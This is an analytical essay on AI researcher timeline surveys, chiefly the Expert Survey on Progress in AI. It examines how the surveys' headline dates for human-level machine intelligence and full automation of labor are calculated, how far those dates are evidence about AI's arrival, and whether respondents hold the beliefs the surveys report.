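# AI researcher timeline surveys as measures of what the field believes

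## What the surveys ask and how their headline dates are made

In AI timeline surveys, researchers estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often when machines will match or exceed humans at all kinds of work. The best-known series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), has had four waves since 2016. Each wave's headline date is the year by which the combined estimates imply a 50% chance that such machines will exist. For the 2023 wave, that year was 2047.

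Surveys of expert opinion on AI timelines predate the ESPAI. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one in 2012–13. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the median dates for a machine passing a Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) were 2020 at 10% confidence, 2040 at 50% and 2075 at 90%. Most of the 21 did AI research, but as AI Impacts points out, people who attend a conference on building AGI probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do. The ESPAI avoids this particular problem by writing to people who publish at the field's main venues, whatever their interest in AGI.

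### The four waves

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the ESPAI. In recent waves it has collected the names of people who published at leading AI venues in the preceding year, looked for their email addresses and sent them a link to an online questionnaire. In the first wave, in 2016, 259 people answered the main timing question, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the main report on the 2022 and 2023 waves. The second wave ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022. AI Impacts sent it to a random half of the authors at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 responded.

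AI Impacts ran the third wave between 5 and 24 October 2023, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR to the venues it drew on. It wrote to 20,066 addresses and offered $50 for completing a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 people answered at least one question, 15% of those with working addresses. The fourth wave followed in December 2024, with 19,874 invitations to authors at the same six venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, reports 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. The fourth wave's results did not come out until September 2026.

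Each date is based on answers from only some of the respondents, because the survey software gives each person a random selection of the questions to keep the questionnaire short. Of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, 1,714 contributed to the date of 2047, and another 774 answered a differently worded version of the same question.

### The two definitions

The first version concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the ESPAI defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second concerns full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

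Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". If a researcher expects machines to outperform surgeons at lower cost by 2045, but expects hospitals and regulators to keep human surgeons until 2080, her answer for surgeons should be 2045. The headline dates are therefore estimates of when machines could do the work, not predictions of mass unemployment or of the year in which AI will have transformed the economy.

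AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asks for the probability of HLMI "existing", but defines FAOL by whether machines "could be built". A respondent might reasonably wonder whether HLMI counts as existing if some laboratory could build it but has not. The survey gives no rule for deciding this, although it does give one for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, which count as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement them in less than a year.

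The two questions are also presented differently. Respondents who receive the HLMI question see the definition and then give their estimates, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Those who receive the FAOL question do not see that assumption. They first estimate when machines could take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated and give an estimate for it, before finally estimating a date for all occupations together. The 2023 date for FAOL was 2116, about 70 years after the date for HLMI, even though the two milestones are nearly equivalent in principle, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

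Articles that quote a date from the survey usually give only the one for HLMI. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven of them gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Two ways of asking for a date

The ESPAI asks each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats, rather than for a single date.

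In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimate how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years format, they estimate the chance of HLMI in 10, 20 and 40 years. (For FAOL, the last interval is 50 years. This mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier wave, and AI Impacts kept it so that the waves would stay comparable.) Each respondent gets one of the two formats at random, with even odds, and keeps it throughout the questionnaire.

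The fixed-years format produces later dates, even though someone who believes that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should be able to express that belief equally well in either format. Because of this format, about half the respondents never name a year, so any "50% year" for them has to be calculated.

### From the answers to a single year

To calculate the dates, Grace and colleagues first discarded incomplete answers and those in which the probability fell over time, since an event cannot be less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. If someone wrote a calendar year such as "2033" where the form asked for a number of years, the researchers converted it to a number of years. In 2023 they entered "never" as 100 million years.

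The analysts then fit a curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities. They need a probability for every year to combine people who answered about different years and different probabilities. The curve is a gamma distribution, from a family often used for waiting times, and its form depends on a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. Its density at *t* years is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · *e*^(−*t*/*θ*). The cumulative version, *F*(*t*), gives the probability that the event has happened within *t* years of the survey, starting at zero and climbing towards 100%. For each respondent, the analysts choose the *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between *F*(*t*) and the three stated probabilities.

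A curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points, so the fit distorts some answers. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives it 99.98%. Yet when he used more flexible curves that match all three points instead of gamma curves, the combined result hardly changed. Extrapolation seems a more serious worry. In the fixed-years format, the median answer for HLMI at 40 years was 50%, so for at least half of that group the 50% year falls at or beyond the last year they were asked about. For FAOL, the median answer at 50 years was only 10%, while the published date, 2116, is 93 years after the survey. Much of that gap comes from the assumed shape of the curve, because few in that group had said anything about the last 43 of those years.

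The third step combines the people. For every year, the analysts take the plain average of all the individual probabilities:

*F̄*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

The resulting curve is the aggregate forecast. The headline date is the year in which it reaches 50%.

They average probabilities rather than years because a few extreme answers can dominate an average of years. In the fixed-probabilities format, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. A handful of "never" answers, each entered as 100 million years, is enough to produce that mean. When probabilities are averaged instead, a "never" answer can lower the curve only by a limited amount, because a probability cannot go below zero.

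### An invented example

Three invented respondents, all answering in the fixed-probabilities format, show what the averaging does. A gives 2, 15 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. B gives 3, 20 and 65 years, and C gives 25, 150 and 500. The simplest gamma curve, with *k* = 1, fits each answer to within about one percentage point. For that curve, the probability after *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the respondent's 50% point.

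| Years after the survey | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 29% | 5% | 24% |
| 20 | 60% | 50% | 9% | 40% |
| 29 | 74% | 63% | 13% | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | 82% | 21% | 64% |
| 150 | >99% | 99% | 50% | 83% |

The median respondent is B, whose even-odds date is 20 years away. The averaged curve reaches 50% at 29 years, a date that none of the three gave. If C had said 30 years instead of 150, with a curve of the same form, the averaged date would fall to about 21 years. If C had said "never", it would rise to about 35. The median would stay at 20 years in both cases.

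In the real data, by contrast, the averaged curve reaches 50% earlier than the median respondent does. Among 2023 respondents who answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, while their averaged curve reached 50% at 17 years. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent reached 50% at 40 years and the averaged curve at 34. Most respondents gave low probabilities for the years soon after the survey, but a minority gave high ones, which raised the average.

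Even so, the headline date is usually called "the median". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls the 2047 result "a median estimate", and Grace and colleagues write of the "median year". This is correct in that 2047 is the median of the averaged distribution, the point with half the probability on either side. But many readers will take it to mean that half the researchers expect HLMI before 2047 and half after, which the calculation does not establish. The misreading makes little difference at the 50% mark in this wave. When Adamczewski took the median of the individual curves instead of their average, the 50% years for HLMI and FAOL came out very close to the published ones.

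The 2023 aggregate forecast for HLMI passes 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. That spread of nearly eighty years combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. Researchers who were each nearly certain of a different decade could produce the same curve. The narrow confidence band around the aggregate forecast in the published graphs shows only how precisely a large sample estimates the average. Adamczewski found that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

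### Two readings of the date

A date made in this way can serve as evidence for two different claims. On the forecast reading, the 2023 result suggests that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people has about an even chance of being feasible by 2047. On the sociological reading, it shows that in October 2023 the averaged expectations of people who had published at six AI venues crossed 50% at 2047. That would remain true even if such machines arrived in 2030 or never.

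## The argument that the dates record belief, not arrival

Critics of the surveys and the people who run them can agree that the dates record what researchers believe. The dispute is about whether the dates are also evidence about arrival. Some hold that they are weak evidence, and others that they are no evidence at all. These views are easy to confuse because "this only tells us what researchers think" can express either one.

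Someone who takes the survey's date as weak evidence of when AI will arrive should let it move her own estimate a little, and should adjust again if the next wave produces a date of 2030. If she takes it as no evidence, neither result should affect her estimate.

### Who holds which view

Grace and colleagues treat the dates as weak evidence. They say experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth" but can be "one important piece of the puzzle". Other pieces they mention include trend extrapolation, comparison with similar past events, economic models, prediction markets and professional forecasters. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, was more positive about expert predictions, calling them "crucial additional information" to go with the "objective evidence" of trends in hardware, task performance and automation.

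Katja Grace, who leads the survey, published AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The *FAQ* responds to the harsher view that even AI experts have "no valid technical basis" for predictions about the future of AI, but does not name anyone who holds it. Taken literally, this view implies that the dates are no evidence of when AI milestones will arrive. Grace grants that researchers' guesses are "probably not a reliable forecast" and does not claim that they have a valid technical basis. She adds that more dedicated analysis is often a better response to the guesses than acting on the exact numbers. She still collects them because they correct a false picture of what the field thinks and because policy has to rest on somebody's guesses anyway.

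Among named critics, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University comes fairly close to the harsher view. In Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, a news article on the 2023 results, Torres says that such polls "don't have a good track record" of projecting breakthroughs. The article also mentions 2012 research that found experts' long-term predictions about AI no more accurate than those of non-experts. Both points about accuracy are reasons to give the dates little weight, but they do not establish that the dates carry no information, because a forecaster with a poor record may still do better than chance.

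Asking researchers for dates can also be useful even if the dates are inaccurate. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a report on a separate 2019 survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) hope to benefit from the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of averaged guesses to beat individual ones. But they also argue that researchers' attitudes give insight into how AI development could evolve and what the field may choose to work on. A researcher who thinks household robots are forty years away will probably not spend her career on them. If enough of her colleagues agree, that belief may delay the robots, whether or not it is well founded.

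Treating survey dates as forecasts affects public argument. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed experts about superintelligent AI. Most placed it more than 25 years away, and he used this to argue that they did not see it as a threat. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, objects that his headline could equally have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Both headlines report the experts' opinion correctly, but they don't show how reliable that opinion is as a guide to when superintelligent AI will come.

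### Reasons to distrust the dates, and the replies

The case against the forecast reading has four main premises, and Grace and colleagues supply most of them in their own list of caveats.

The respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They may lack the general skills of good forecasters, such as checking how often similar predictions have come true. They may also know little about non-technical influences on progress, such as how much money investors will provide. Grace and colleagues cite research in which subject-matter experts forecast poorly, but they argue that AI researchers are still among the best-placed people to make an educated guess, because they know the technology and have watched it develop.

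One way to test this premise is to compare experts with people who are known to forecast well. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers about AGI in April and May 2026. It put the same questions to superforecasters, who have an unusually accurate record on earlier forecasting questions. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. A lack of forecasting skill therefore does not seem to shift the experts' dates much. The two groups could still share a mistake, since they have access to much the same news and benchmark results.

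The lack of feedback is harder to fix. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, she can check whether it rained on about 70% of such days and adjust. A researcher who in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061 may have to wait 45 years to learn the result of a single forecast.

Shorter-range questions partly fill this gap. The ESPAI asks about narrower tasks, and the 2023 survey covered 39 of them, with around 250 estimates for each. Respondents gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, so by 2033 analysts should be able to check many of those forecasts. But that will not establish that people who forecast well over ten years also forecast well over thirty.

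The Forecasting Research Institute ties its AGI forecast to an observable outcome. It asks for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen. But that outcome is itself an opinion. If most of the panel decided in 2040 that some system was AGI, a forecast of 2040 would count as correct even if the panel had misjudged the system.

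Answers also shift with wording. In 2023, the two question formats gave figures of 17 and 34 years for HLMI, so at least one must be off by eight and a half years or more. In the fourth wave, according to Portfolio, the date for HLMI was 2042 and the date for FAOL was 2098. If the two definitions describe the same event, at least one of these dates is wrong by 28 years or more. Grace and colleagues conclude that even the average answer to a particular question may not be an accurate guide. They therefore use several wordings, report the differences, and combine the answers from the two formats. Combining them prevents either format from determining the date alone, but it does not show which format was closer to the truth.

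The last premise is that researchers disagree too widely for most of them to be right. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, like those in the ESPAI, disagreed widely. In an earlier result, they estimated the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. (These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize.) The top quartile of experts put the chance at 81% and the bottom quartile at 30% (summarized in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

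Researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news article, reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. Of these, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll is small, and some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AGI. The poll's definition was a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and two people who agree about what current systems can do might disagree about whether those systems meet it.

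### What averaging can and cannot repair

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace accepts that because the predictions vary so much, individual respondents must on average be fairly inaccurate. She adds that this does not show whether the group's combined judgment is good. Grace and colleagues likewise note that the average of many noisy predictions can be relatively accurate.

The arithmetic shows what this reply depends on. Suppose that each person's guess at the date is

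*x*ᵢ = *T* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *T* is the true date, *b* is an error that everyone shares and *e*ᵢ is that person's own error. If the personal errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *n* guesses will be *T* + *b*, give or take about *σ*/√*n*. With a *σ* of 30 years and the 1,714 people who contributed to the 2023 HLMI date, that margin is about 0.7 years. The personal errors have almost vanished. The shared error *b* remains in full. If everyone leans 15 years too late, so does the average, and adding another ten thousand respondents would not help. (The ESPAI averages probabilities rather than years, but this does not remove shared errors either.)

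So the dates can still be read as forecasts despite wide disagreement, which may even be a good sign if people reached their answers independently. Shared error is the greater worry, and the survey data give some reason to suspect it. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. Since the true date is the same for both groups, and their averages differ by more than chance would explain, members of at least one group must tend to share an error. An error shared by the whole field would be harder to detect, because there would be no other group to compare it with.

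Grace's remaining reply is that policymakers rely on a guess about the future, whether or not they say so, when they decide whether to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully. Where no trustworthy quantitative model exists, she argues in the FAQ, the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever happens to make the decision. That seems right as far as it goes, since a minister can't avoid the question by declaring it unanswerable. But the argument assumes that researchers' guesses are at least somewhat better than the minister's own. If researchers' guesses contain no information about when the technology will arrive, substituting them for the minister's won't improve the decision.

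### When a reported belief is evidence

Bayes' rule makes that assumption precise. Call HLMI "near" if it will be feasible by 2050 and "far" if it will not, and let the "report" be a survey whose headline date falls before 2050. The rule is then:

*P*(near | report) / *P*(far | report) = [*P*(near) / *P*(far)] × [*P*(report | near) / *P*(report | far)]

The left side gives the odds after hearing the report. The first bracket on the right gives the odds before hearing it, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the report would be if HLMI were near with how probable it would be if HLMI were far. If researchers would give the same answers either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however sincere, expert or numerous the researchers are.

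Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 40% chance that HLMI is near, or odds of 2 to 3. The table shows what she would conclude under three invented assumptions about how researchers' answers depend on the truth.

| Assumption about researchers | Chance of the report if near | Chance of the report if far | Likelihood ratio | Her new probability of "near" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They would answer the same either way | 60% | 60% | 1 | 40% |
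| Their answers track the truth slightly | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 50% |
| Their answers track the truth well | 80% | 20% | 4 | 73% |

In the middle row, for example, odds of 2 to 3 multiplied by 1.5 give even odds.

The view that the dates are no evidence requires a ratio of exactly 1, which is hard to defend because it would mean that nothing researchers see in their work depends even slightly on how far away HLMI is. A ratio of 1.05 is easier to believe, and it would raise the reader's 40% only to about 41%. A critic who says the dates are no evidence may mean that they are almost none, and for most purposes the difference will not matter much.

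Researchers in the ESPAI series have not always placed human-level AI the same number of years away, which would be one way to get a ratio close to 1. The HLMI date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024, as Portfolio points out, so researchers' answers clearly respond to something.

Researchers can change their dates in response to events without those dates tracking when HLMI will arrive. A change is evidence about arrival only to the extent that researchers would have seen and said different things if HLMI were far away. Suppose a fluent chatbot were equally likely to appear 20 years before HLMI or 100 years before it. If researchers brought their dates forward because the chatbot impressed them, they would do so in both cases, and the change would not help tell the two cases apart. If they did so because of a result that would be unlikely unless HLMI were close,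 the change would be good evidence that it is close. A published headline date does not show which kind of reason led to it.

The ratio also depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who follows AI benchmarks closely may already have taken into account most of what the respondents were reacting to. She then learns from the survey only what the respondents know beyond that, and the ratio may be near 1 even if they are good forecasters. A legislator who has never looked at a benchmark could reasonably learn more from the same date. This is probably why Grace's argument about policy is more convincing for ministers than for specialists.

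### What the forecasting record shows

The percentages in the table are invented because there are no repeated observations of whether HLMI arrived. Shorter-range forecasts are the only available substitute for those observations.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives the most favorable verdict on the ESPAI. Written after the release of ChatGPT, it checks the 2016 wave's 32 milestones by comparing events with the median year researchers had predicted for each. It concludes that the researchers were "just right" overall, neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, although it calls the grading hard and subjective. Predictions that were too early and too late can cancel out in an overall verdict, so this one is better evidence of the group's general sense of pace than of the accuracy of its date for any one milestone.

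The 2022 and 2023 surveys repeated 18 tasks from 2016, and the forecasts had moved later for 15 of them, according to Grace and colleagues. This is weaker evidence that the 2016 forecasts were over-optimistic than it seems, because the researchers kept old tasks in the questionnaire even if they thought AI had already achieved them. The fitted curve starts at zero probability on the day of the survey, so even a finished task gets a future date.

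The forecast for an AI-written bestseller has moved the other way. Zhang and colleagues compare their 2019 survey with the 2016 one and find that the 50% date for a New York Times bestselling novel fell from 2059 to 2034, cutting the expected wait from 43 years to 15. They suggest that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, may explain the change. By 2023 the date was roughly 2030, about seven years away, according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). The shift between 2016 and 2019 is a reason to expect that the HLMI date could move by decades too, and that its 50% year is a poor guide to how much researchers will still have to learn.

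The mathematics forecast may be a clearer miss. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem, which puts the mathematics at about 2050. Solving a Millennium Prize Problem was one of the survey's milestones. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey of young mathematicians, mentions in passing that an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, was announced in September 2026. Neither the proof's correctness nor the amount of help the system had from people has been verified. If mathematicians accept the solution, the milestone will have come more than two decades before its 50% date and about four years before the expected date for the novel.

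The forecast for a bestselling novel is difficult to score because it concerns when AI could write one, not when one is published. AI might have become able to do this without any publisher or reader noticing.

Even an accepted proof would not show that the 2023 forecast was unreasonable, because a 50% date of 2050 leaves some probability for earlier years. On the simplest gamma curve, with even odds at 27 years, the chance of success within the first three years is 1 − 2^(−3/27), or about 7%. Critics would also be choosing this task after seeing the result. Respondents gave six tasks less than an even chance of being feasible within ten years. If each had an independent 7% chance of an early success, at least one would succeed within three years about 37% of the time. An accepted proof would count against the forecast, but much less than the gap of more than twenty years suggests.

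More recent evidence comes from other groups of forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 round, panelists forecast how long a software task AI models would be able to complete with 80% reliability. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures this length in hours of skilled human work. When the round opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.

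On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The result covered more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert had expected over eight months. Unless progress nearly stops for the rest of 2026, both medians will prove too low. Many panelists had presumably answered before METR published the result, so part of the error may have come from outdated information rather than poor judgment about the pace of research. Even so, well-informed people underestimated how much progress would occur within months.

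Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, checked a larger set of forecasts for the end of 2025, made by 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest. The AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. These forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they poorly represent the authors ESPAI surveys. The first five rows below are benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability.

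| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
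| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Respondents predicted test scores better than they predicted how much customers would spend on AI. Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only one was too high, but the revenue forecast was much too low. The questionnaire gave an out-of-date starting figure for revenue, when the true one at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that the forecast would still have been too low with the correct figure, because many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

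RE-Bench is also relevant to an ESPAI milestone. In 2023, researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune an open-source language model on its own by 2028. One of RE-Bench's seven problems is to fine-tune a small language model, and by the end of 2025 the best average score was above the human baseline. This suggests the milestone arrived early, but the average covers only five of the seven problems and does not show how well AI did on fine-tuning in particular.

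A one-year benchmark record can't show whether the ESPAI's dates for HLMI are too late or too early. These underestimates might suggest that the dates should be earlier, but people have also proposed the opposite correction. The 2016 reply to Etzioni quotes a judgment about an expert survey that its numbers "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates".

One of Epoch AI's results suggests that accuracy on short-term forecasts may be very weak evidence of accuracy on HLMI dates. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later made about equally accurate predictions for 2025. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree by decades about HLMI, because one thinks the tests measure most of what matters and the other thinks they leave out the hard part.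 Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it will take several decades.

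## Whether respondents hold the beliefs that the surveys report

On the sociological reading, a survey can correctly record what researchers expected even if they turn out to be decades wrong about HLMI, but only if they had an expectation before AI Impacts wrote to them. A researcher who has never wondered when machines will do every human job can still type "30" into a box, and her answer counts as much as anyone else's. If most answers come about this way, the headline date measures neither when HLMI will arrive nor what researchers believe about it.

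### Answers from people without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem for opinion polls in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing coins.

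Converse doubted that people were simply changing their minds, because opinions that change gradually should drift further in four years than in two. On one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 ones. He concluded that a minority held firm opinions and that the rest gave more or less random answers, which he later called non-attitudes.

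In the simplest version of his model, a share *s* of people hold fixed opinions and everyone else tosses a coin each time. The share who take the same side twice is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

If that share is 13 in 20, *s* is 30%. The other 70% would have no opinion at all, yet the overall result would barely move from one interview to the next, because the coin tosses of a large crowd always split close to evenly. (Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions, rather than missing opinions, caused much of the instability.)

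John Zaller and Stanley Feldman gave a less bleak account in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that most people have many considerations about an issue, some of which conflict. When asked for an opinion, people average over the considerations that come to mind, which depend partly on the wording of the question and the questions before it. A machine learning researcher who watched a language model repair her code that morning might say HLMI is 15 years away. If she had just watched a robot drop a cup, she might say 60. Her answer wouldn't be random, but it also wouldn't be a date she had in mind before she was asked.

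If Converse's model fits the ESPAI, the average of the answers is mostly noise, but if Zaller and Feldman are right, it reflects the thoughts that a particular question brings to researchers' minds.

### Bourdieu's objection

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu attacked polling more broadly in a 1972 lecture, *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*. He argued that pollsters assume that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that everyone agrees the questions are worth asking. He thought that pollsters who add up answers on these assumptions create the "public opinion" they claim to measure.

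The ESPAI makes versions of all three assumptions. It invites every author at its venues to give dates, whether or not they have thought about them before. The aggregate forecast weights respondents' curves equally, so someone who has never considered the matter counts as much as someone who works on it daily. AI Impacts also chose the concepts that respondents are asked to date. A researcher who thinks "every task" is too vague to date can skip the question, but her doubt will not appear in the result.

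The philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research that Grace and colleagues report. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace rejects the suspicion that this biases the survey, writing that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of biasing the results. But Bourdieu's complaint was about who decides what everyone else must have an opinion on, and it would stand even if the funders had no interest in the answers.

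His critique probably applies less to AI researchers than to the general public, because researchers know the technology and many of the survey's questions concern their own work. The assumption that all opinions are worth the same does little harm as long as readers treat the aggregate forecast as an average of individual expectations and not as the field's considered verdict. Only the assumption that everyone has an opinion could invalidate the sociological reading if it is false, and the survey data allow some checks on it.

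### How far wording moves the dates

In 2023, respondents put HLMI 17 years away when asked in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away when asked in the fixed-years format. The software assigns the formats at random, so the two groups should hold the same views on average, and the format alone probably accounts for the doubling.

The same effect appeared in 2016, 2022 and the separate 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2019 fixed-probabilities answers as 57% shorter, but they take that figure from a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about 43%. They also warn that none of the effects in that analysis would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested. That the effect appeared in four surveys is better evidence than the 2019 result alone.

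Someone who vaguely believes that HLMI is "some decades off" could honestly answer 17 years in one format and 34 in the other. The twofold difference between formats therefore fits a vague belief at least as well as it fits no belief at all.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger and harder to explain. It has appeared in every wave, and Grace and colleagues give these dates for the first three:

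| Wave | 50% date, HLMI | 50% date, FAOL | Gap | 10% date, HLMI | 10% date, FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2025 | 2036 | 11 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is smaller in years at 10% than at 50%, but about as large in proportion. In 2023, the wait for FAOL was 3.5 times the wait for HLMI at the 10% mark and 3.9 times at the 50% mark. Extrapolating the FAOL curve into the next century can't fully explain the gap, because the 10% date for FAOL was 14 years away, well within the period that respondents answered about.

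Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Slate Star Codex (2017), that the 2016 gap made it hard to argue that AI experts "actually have a strong opinion on this". (He disclosed that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend, so any personal bias would presumably have made him less critical.) He added that the experts often contradict themselves, but the survey's design can't show that. Each respondent got either the HLMI question or the FAOL question, so the contradiction is between two groups of people.

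### Possible explanations of the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If HLMI and FAOL describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect. They also suggest that respondents may see the two as less closely connected than they appear, or that other differences between the questions matter. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the FAOL question follows a series of questions about particular jobs.

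The disruption assumption cannot explain most of the gap. By 2037 the 2023 curve for HLMI is above 20%, which it passed in 2031, while the curve for FAOL has only reached 10%. Suppose respondents in both groups held the same beliefs, and the FAOL group gave lower figures only because they allowed for wars or other disasters that would halt research. They would then have to think such a disaster had at least a 50% chance of happening by 2037, which few researchers can have believed.

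The questions about jobs are a more promising explanation. The last of them, just before FAOL, asks for a job that machines will be slow to take over. In 2023 the most common category was computing and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, so many respondents had just been thinking about work like their own. Alexander suggests that researchers know in detail how hard their own job is but have a cruder picture of other people's. On Zaller and Feldman's account, respondents who have just been reminded of those details should give later dates.

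The dates for single jobs fit this explanation, since respondents gave late dates for these as well as for all jobs together. In 2016, according to Slate Star Codex, they put the automation of AI research 80 years away and HLMI about 45 years away. Machines that can do every task can do AI research, so its automation should not come after HLMI. In 2023, respondents again dated surgery and AI research later than HLMI.

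The two groups may also have had different things in mind. "Every task" may suggest short, self-contained work such as translating a page, whereas "all occupations" suggests years of responsibility for patients or staff. If so, both groups could have answered sincerely, but most readers would be misinterpreting the HLMI date. AI Impacts could distinguish between these explanations by asking some people about FAOL without the questions about jobs, and others about HLMI after those questions.

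### How many had thought about the question

The 2023 survey asked people how much they had already thought about the timing of HLMI or something like it. Only 7.6% answered "a great deal". Grace and colleagues cite this figure to show that people with an ideological stake in AI's future did not dominate the sample. But it also makes the survey harder to treat as a measure of what the field believes, because it suggests that most respondents were estimating a date for something they had not studied closely.

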